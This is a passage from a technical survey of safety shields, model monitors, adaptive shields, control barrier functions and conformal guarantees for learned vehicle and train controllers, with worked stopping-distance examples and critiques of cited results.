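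Their one crash with the rule in force exposed another limit of the simulator, which reports only the four nearest cars ahead. On a three-lane road, the car directly in front can be missing from the list when others are closer. In this crash, the leader appeared in the list only while the controlled car was passing a car in another lane, and with one decision per second the controlled car reacted too late. With two decisions per second there were no crashes. The simulator also reports cars only up to 200 metres away. A follower travelling at 40 m/s with guaranteed braking of less than 4 m/s² needs more than 200 metres to stop for a stationary car.

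Bombarda and colleagues also measured how far the cars travelled. At one decision per second, the ordinary agent covered 970 metres of the single lane in 100 seconds. Under their most cautious rule, it covered 80 metres. It dropped back until no leader was in view. The rule then no longer applied, but the agent slowed to a halt anyway. Under a version of the rule that also ordered "faster" when there was plenty of room, the agent covered 1,440 metres, but the rule overrode 40% of its decisions.

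In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) run a model checker while the car drives. The checker goes through the agent's actions in order of preference and picks the first that cannot lead to an unsafe state before the next check. A state is unsafe if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds. They report that this shield prevented collisions effectively and reduced driving efficiency only slightly.

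Looking only as far as the next check keeps the computation short, but the two-second limit is not an invariant. Suppose a follower is closing at 25 m/s on a leader that is 50 metres ahead and holding its speed. The time to collision is two seconds, so the state is acceptable. But if the follower can brake at 5 m/s² at most, the gap would have to shrink by 62.5 metres before the speeds matched, so it will crash even at full braking. The invariant of Prebet and colleagues rules out such a state in advance.

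In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) examine how well a controlled car copes when its surroundings deviate from expected conditions. They modelled the highway in their own tool, Stark, and used statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a property holds from many simulated runs. This method can handle disturbances that the dL model leaves out, but its estimate covers only the disturbances the user has described. Like the dL model, it does not cover a leader that brakes harder than described.

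## Acting when the model is wrong or uncertain

Prebet and colleagues kept their shield running even though the simulator contradicted its model. A car on the road faces the same decision about its shield when its monitor reports a mismatch, because it still has to choose an action for the next control cycle. Engineers can also prepare for a mismatch by verifying several models, choosing more cautious constants, or having the car measure values they don't know beforehand. Each response preserves a different part of the original guarantee.

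### Letting the learner choose freely

Justified Speculative Control (JSC) lifts its restrictions when the last observed motion contradicts the model. Fulton and Platzer tested this in 2018 by adding a disturbance to their relative-distance simulator that suddenly shrank the gap by 2 units with 5% probability.

With disturbances, the JSC policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the 12,848 starting states after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps. Without disturbances, they had crashed from none. The number of starts from which JSC followed steadily hardly changed (484 with disturbances after 100,000 steps, compared with 473 without). Fulton and Platzer attribute all of JSC's crashes to the disturbances. Plain Q-learning crashed from between 10,546 and 10,950 starting states, but it had crashed almost as often without disturbances, so comparing it with JSC reveals little about their effect.

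In another variant, when the model doesn't apply, the agent earns reward for getting closer to a state that the model does describe. The table shows how many starting states led to a crash.

| Probability of a disturbance | JSC | JSC with reward for returning to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer conclude that the variant does better as disturbances become more frequent, but the evidence for this is weak. The crash counts differ by at most seven, and if crashes are independent rare events, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about nine between two counts of this size.

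The disturbance was also a mild test of speculation. The model monitor checks only the most recent step, so after a single jolt the agent can choose one action without restrictions, which return if the next motion fits the model. On a wet road, by contrast, the mismatch lasts for the whole trip.

Fulton and Platzer argue that a failed model no longer justifies its restrictions, since it may forbid safe actions and permit dangerous ones. This is their reply to the objection that JSC removes the protection when the car most needs it.

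The reply is correct about the proof, but it doesn't show that the agent should be free to choose any action. Suppose a follower in the relative model is closing at 10 m/s on a leader that holds its speed. The follower can brake at 6 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and decide every tenth of a second. It needs a gap of at least 8.3 metres to brake without a collision. A jolt cuts the gap from 11 metres to 9, and the monitor raises an alarm. The new state still satisfies the invariant, so if the jolt was a single event, the theorem applies again and the controller monitor would allow only braking. JSC instead lets the agent accelerate. If it does, a tenth of a second later the gap is 8 metres and the follower needs 8.7, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

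Freedom to try other actions helps when the model's own remedy is harmful. In the simulator that Prebet and colleagues started with, "slower" could make the car speed up, and a learner with this freedom might have discovered that. But it would have needed many attempts, which are possible in a simulator but not in an emergency. When one car follows another, braking harder never shortens the distance to the leader, whatever is wrong with the model. It therefore makes sense to keep the restriction after an alarm and to brake if the invariant no longer holds. Neither this rule nor speculation guarantees safety once the car has left the invariant.

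### Several models at once

In 2019, Fulton and Platzer proposed a more cautious method in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extension of JSC in which the agent starts with a finite set of plausible models and discards those that its observations contradict. An action has to be safe under every model not yet discarded.

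Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether the follower's brakes deliver 4 or 6 m/s², and verifies a model for each. Both cars travel at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s², and the other constants are those of the standard example. The 4 m/s² model requires a gap of 60.8 metres before the follower may accelerate, and the 6 m/s² model requires 22.8. While both models remain possible, the follower needs 60.8 metres. If it then brakes fully and slows at 6 m/s², it can discard the 4 m/s² model and reduce the gap to 22.8 metres.

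This works only if the models make exact predictions. A model in which the brakes deliver *at least* 4 m/s² also allows braking at 6 m/s², so no observation of good brakes can rule it out. The follower must also brake hard at some point, because both models predict the same motion in gentle driving. It could do this deliberately on an empty road.

If one of the models is correct, the follower has the full guarantee from the start, since the correct model is never discarded and every action satisfies it. If the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², neither model is correct. A full braking test with precise sensors contradicts both models, so the system can detect that it has no valid model left. With less precise sensors, or without a braking test, the system keeps the 4 m/s² model. The follower then accelerates at a gap of 60.8 metres when it needs 77.1. If the leader makes an emergency stop at that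 moment, the follower hits it at about 10.7 m/s, without any prior alarm.

The remaining models are also not guaranteed to agree on any action. One might require the car to brake for the leader while another requires it to speed up because of a fast car behind.

### The price of wide margins

The simplest response to uncertainty is to assume more pessimistic values for the model's constants. The original proof then applies unchanged, provided the real values lie within the wider limits. However, cars must keep larger gaps, so a road can carry fewer of them.

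Loos and colleagues examined this drawback in their 2013 analysis of the radio-based ACC that hands control to the driver if no message arrives before a timeout. The cars broadcast ten times a second. The timeout serves as ε because each decision must stay safe until the next message arrives or the timeout expires.

To measure efficiency, they replaced the 2011 model's free choice of acceleration with a formula for the greatest acceleration that is safe if the leader brakes fully from that moment on. They proved in KeYmaera, with 334 manual steps, that this controller avoids collisions. They also showed by hand that any greater acceleration could lead to a collision. Both cars can brake at up to 10 m/s².

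Loos and colleagues scored each state from 0, if only full braking is safe, to 1, if the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s². They multiplied the score by the probability that a message arrives in time, then averaged over all safe states with speeds between 45 and 75 mph and gaps of up to 200 metres. The best timeout was 3.2 seconds, with an efficiency of 0.709.

The score is hard to interpret as a description of traffic. Holding a constant speed already scores 0.83 because the scale includes so much braking. The average also counts 190-metre gaps as often as 30-metre gaps.

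By their formula, a follower travelling at the same speed as the car ahead may hold its speed only if the gap is at least the distance it covers during the timeout. At 30 m/s, that is 96 metres for a timeout of 3.2 seconds and 15 metres for half a second. In the radio model that Loos and colleagues use, more than 99.9% of messages arrive at 15 metres, 96% at 50 metres and 42% at 100 metres. A short timeout is therefore better in every respect for cars that already follow closely, and the optimum of 3.2 seconds comes largely from the states with long gaps and poor reception. However, the model treats lost messages as independent, and an obstacle that blocks several in a row would make short timeouts less attractive. Loos and colleagues suggest that a more realistic distribution of states might permit closer following.

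The next table converts gaps into traffic flow, assuming every car is 5 metres long, travels at 30 m/s and keeps exactly the gap shown. The last row uses the gap for holding speed, and the other calculated rows use the gap the 2011 test requires before the follower may accelerate.

| Basis for the gap | Gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard example (b = 6, B = 8 m/s², ε = 0.1 s) | 22.8 | 3,880 |
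| Ordinary ACC time gap of 1.5 s | 45.0 | 2,160 |
| Standard example with b = 4 m/s² | 60.8 | 1,640 |
| b = 4, B = 10 m/s², ε = 0.5 s | 90.4 | 1,130 |
| 2013 controller with a 3.2 s timeout | 96.0 | 1,070 |

An engineer who is cautious about all three constants at once therefore gets about half the flow of an ordinary ACC setting.

### Measuring the brakes on the way

A car or train that starts with wide margins can narrow them once it has measured its own behaviour. Feng and colleagues developed a language for specifying shields that do this, and proved under what conditions these shields are safe. In one example, a train with an unknown braking response must stop before a point on the track.

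The problem and the symbols are those of the stop-line car. The controller commands an acceleration u between −b and A, but the train's actual acceleration is

`a = θu + φ`

where θ and φ are unknown constants. Worn brakes make θ smaller, and a constant push, such as a downhill slope, makes φ larger. Here b is only the hardest braking the controller can command. The shield knows three bounds, θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max and φ ≤ φ_max, so the braking it can count on is θ_min·b − φ_max. The invariant is the familiar one with this value in place of b:

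`x + v²/(2(θ_min·b − φ_max)) ≤ m`

Suppose a full brake command is 1 m/s², θ lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed deceleration is then only 0.5 m/s², and at that rate a train travelling at 40 m/s needs 1,600 metres to stop.

Before accepting a command u, the shield calculates where the train would stop if it carried out u for a full cycle and then braked fully. Feng and colleagues use θ_max·u + φ_max as the acceleration during that cycle. This is cautious when u is positive, but when u is negative a larger θ means stronger braking, so the formula as printed can overestimate the braking. With the values above and ε = 1 second, a train 1,600 metres from the line passes the test with u = −0.5, but in the worst case the bounds allow, it would stop 24 metres past the line. Using θ_min for braking commands corrects the error.

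The train measures its actual acceleration, with random noise, while it drives. Two readings at different commands give an estimate of θ, because φ cancels:

`θ ≈ (reading 1 − reading 2)/(u₁ − u₂)`

Suppose the train's measured acceleration is 0.01 m/s² when coasting and −0.46 m/s² when the command is −0.5 m/s². The estimate is then 0.47/0.5 = 0.94. If the noise in each reading is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14. A lower bound with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong is 4.75 standard deviations below the estimate, at 0.27. The shield already has a better bound of 0.6, so it keeps that one.

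Averaging 100 such pairs cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, and if the average stays the same, the lower bound rises to 0.87. The 100 coasting readings also show that φ is at most 0.034, again with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The deceleration that can be relied on is then about 0.84 m/s², so the train needs about 950 metres to stop instead of 1,600.

### A guarantee with a budget

Each new bound carries a small risk of being wrong, and these risks add up. Feng and colleagues therefore give the shield a safety budget, δ, the total probability of failure the designer will tolerate. Every update uses part of it. In the example, the two new bounds used two millionths. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating and keeps its last bounds.

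The theorem states that if the train starts inside the invariant with correct bounds, it remains safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This holds for a trip of any length, because only new statistical conclusions add to the probability of failure, not driving itself.

If the software could look at the readings and keep only the favourable ones, the bounds would be wrong far more often than calculated. The proof has to rule this out, so the component that chooses which readings to average may see when and where the train took them, but not their values. It also may not reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because the earlier result has already influenced where the train went. Since this component can't make a bound unsound, a learning algorithm can control it.

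Feng and colleagues tested the method on a related example with its own shield, in which trains run over tracks of unknown slope. The table gives averages over three training runs. The tracks vary in the first two rows, and a train repeatedly crosses the same hill in the third.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
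| Irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Regular tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Same hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered about 80 to 90% of the reward lost with the fixed shield on the varied tracks, and about half on the single hill. The absence of crashes is only weak evidence for the probabilities in the theorem, because the budgets were too small for any failures to be expected. The simulated noise also had the properties that the proof assumes.

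For the varied tracks, the shield had a new failure budget of one in ten million for each run. A fleet that made ten million trips a day, with the same budget for each trip, could average one failure a day and still be within the guarantee.

The brake example would transfer to the follower in an ACC system, but tyre grip poses a serious difficulty. The equation a = θu + φ lets the train predict the effect of full braking from gentle braking, whereas gentle braking in a car gives no information about the limit of the tyres' grip. A car that learned θ from ordinary following on a wet road would estimate with high confidence that it can brake at 6 m/s² when the road allows only 4. The method would then replace an unknown braking value with the wrong assumption that the brake response is linear, and the error would be hard to see because the statistical calculation itself would be correct.

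### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often express the same idea of a safe region without a theorem prover. A control barrier function is a number h, calculated from the current state, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may choose only actions for which

`h′ ≥ −α(h)`

where h′ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For h to qualify as a barrier function, some available action has to satisfy the inequality in every safe state. The condition h ≥ 0 is then an invariant, like those in the previous proofs.

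Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, applies this to an ACC that must keep a time gap of 1.8 seconds. The barrier function is h = gap − 1.8v_f, and α(h) is simply h. If the car's acceleration a_f is known, the condition becomes

`a_f ≤ (v_l − v_f + h)/1.8`

The simulation starts with the follower at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a leader at 10 m/s. The margin h is 15 metres, so the right side is zero and the follower may not accelerate.

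Rolling resistance and air drag also affect the acceleration, and the controller doesn't know their three coefficients, only a limit on their overall size. A robust controller assumes the worst combination within that limit. Kamaldar's adaptive controller uses its current estimate of the coefficients without any margin and corrects the estimate while driving.

A correction that comes too late could cause a violation, so Kamaldar ties the correction to the barrier. The proof uses the sum of the car's deviation from its desired speed, the squared error of the estimates, and a term that becomes infinite as h approaches zero. The update rule keeps this sum finite at all times, so h can't reach zero. The estimates update faster as the car approaches the edge of the safe region. The guarantee doesn't require the estimates to become correct, and in the ACC simulation they didn't. It also holds under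 bounded errors in the measured acceleration.

Both controllers kept the time gap. Beyond the required 1.8 seconds, the robust one left 6.27 metres on average and the adaptive one 0.53.

Most of this difference comes from the robust controller's limit on the coefficients, which oddly permits negative values. The controller therefore has to allow for air resistance that pushes the car forward, an imaginary push of 7.6 m/s² at 25 m/s. If it assumed only that resistance never pushes the car forward, the same equations would give an average margin of about 1.3 metres in steady following, and adaptation would save less than a metre.

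The simulated braking limit also conflicts with the definition of a barrier function. The wheels can decelerate the car at no more than a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.5 m/s², and simulated drag adds another 2 m/s² at 25 m/s. A follower travelling at 25 m/s, 45 metres behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s, is on the edge of the safe region and would have to decelerate at 8.3 m/s² to stay inside it. The simulation never reached such a state.

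The leader in the simulation also does not make an emergency stop. When both cars travel at 18 m/s, the barrier function allows a gap of 32.4 metres. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower only at 2.5 m/s², the invariant of the 2011 model requires about 45 metres, ignoring drag. A barrier function based on a time gap proves that the follower keeps that gap as long as its brakes are strong enough, but it doesn't replace the calculation of stopping distances.

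### When even the equations are learned

The form of the equations is known in Kamaldar's controller, and only three numbers are missing. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, start with a model of the motion learned entirely from data, such as a neural network. They have no theoretical limit on the model's errors, so they measure the errors.

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past errors to bound a new one. For a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the engineer can drive 99 test runs of fixed length, none of them used in training, and record the largest prediction error in each. The bound q is the largest of these 99 errors. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it exceeds q with a probability of at most 1%. The controller then applies a stricter barrier condition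 that allows for an error of size q at every moment.

Hsu and Tsukamoto obtain a probability of at least 99% that the car stays in the safe region throughout one run, without assuming anything about the kind of model or the distribution of its errors.

The number of test runs needed grows quickly with the required level of safety. Showing a failure rate of one in a million takes almost a million runs. The guarantee also weakens over longer drives. If each run lasts 30 seconds, an hour of driving contains 120 of them. With a permitted failure rate of 1% each, the risks could add up to more than 100%, so there is no guarantee for the hour. The invariant proofs and the train's safety budget don't have this problem.

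The guarantee also depends on the new run resembling the test runs. The exact condition is called exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs carries no information. A guarantee based on test runs on dry roads does not extend to rain. Runs in ordinary traffic contain few emergency stops, so a large error that occurs only in emergency stops may not appear among the 99. Because q changes what the controller does, it can also lead the car into situations that never occurred in the test runs.

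### When the system changes after it has been measured

A car's braking performance can change during a trip, for instance when it starts to rain. This is dangerous when the car uses a method that learns, because it no longer keeps the wide margin that would have protected it.

The shield of Feng and colleagues can only tighten its bounds on constants. Suppose it has raised the lower bound on the train's braking to 0.84 m/s², and then wet leaves on the rails reduce θ to 0.7. The train's real braking falls to about 0.67 m/s². The shield would still let it travel at 40 m/s until it is 950 metres from the line, and the train would stop about 240 metres past the line. With the original bounds, it would have stopped in time.

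One remedy is to discard what was learned earlier. For trains that face a new track in each run, Feng and colleagues restore the initial bounds at the start of every run. This protects against changes between runs but not during them, and each reset uses another budget.

Their shield for unknown slopes handles this better by assuming that the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre of track. A measurement is fully valid only where the train took it, and the bound loosens by k for every metre the train travels. If k is 0.0005 m/s² per metre, the bound loosens by 0.05 m/s² over 100 metres unless new readings tighten it. The same principle could apply to a car's grip where grip changes gradually, but at the edge of a patch of ice it can drop from 6 to 1 m/s² within a car's length. Any k large enough to allow for that would make old measurements useless almost immediately.

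Kamaldar also assumes constant coefficients. If they vary slowly, the variation can be treated as an extra disturbance with a known limit, but a proper extension to changing coefficients remains future work. Hsu and Tsukamoto offer a version of their method that gives more weight to test runs resembling the present situation. The guaranteed probability then falls by an amount that depends on how much conditions have changed, and the car usually can't determine that change.

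A model monitor is still useful alongside all of these methods because it can compare each motion with the learned bounds and restore the original wide margins after an alarm. The car may already be too close for those margins by then, so the monitor reduces the danger but does not remove it.

### What each response still takes for granted

| Response | What engineers no longer need to know | What they assume instead | What remains guaranteed |
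|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice after an alarm | Which actions are safe outside the model | The learner chooses well without the model | Nothing until the car is back in the invariant and the model fits |
| Several candidate models | Which model is correct | One of them is | No collision on a trip of any length |
| Wider constants | Exact values of b, B and ε | The real values lie within the wider limits | The same, with longer gaps |
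| Adaptive shield | The brakes' response | Its mathematical form, the noise distribution, and constant values or a limit on their change | Safety on a trip of any length, with probability 1 − δ |
| Adaptive barrier function | The resistance coefficients | Constant values within a known limit, and sufficient brakes | The chosen gap, on a trip of any length |
| Barrier function with learned dynamics | The equations of motion | New runs resemble the test runs | Safety for one run, with a chosen probability |

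An engineer can combine several of these approaches. A sensible ACC design would start with wide bounds on the constants, narrow them only for constants the car can measure reliably, and return to the wide bounds after an alarm.

The car can't measure B, the leader's hardest possible braking. A follower can test its own brakes, but it can observe only how hard the leader has braked so far. If the leader has braked at 7 m/s², B is at least 7, but even a thousand gentler stops wouldn't rule out braking at 9. In a study of aircraft collision avoidance, Feng and colleagues handle a comparable problem with a shield that treats an approaching aircraft as hostile until its movements show that it is also following the avoidance rules. Drivers follow no such rule about how hard they may brake, so the engineer has to supply B.
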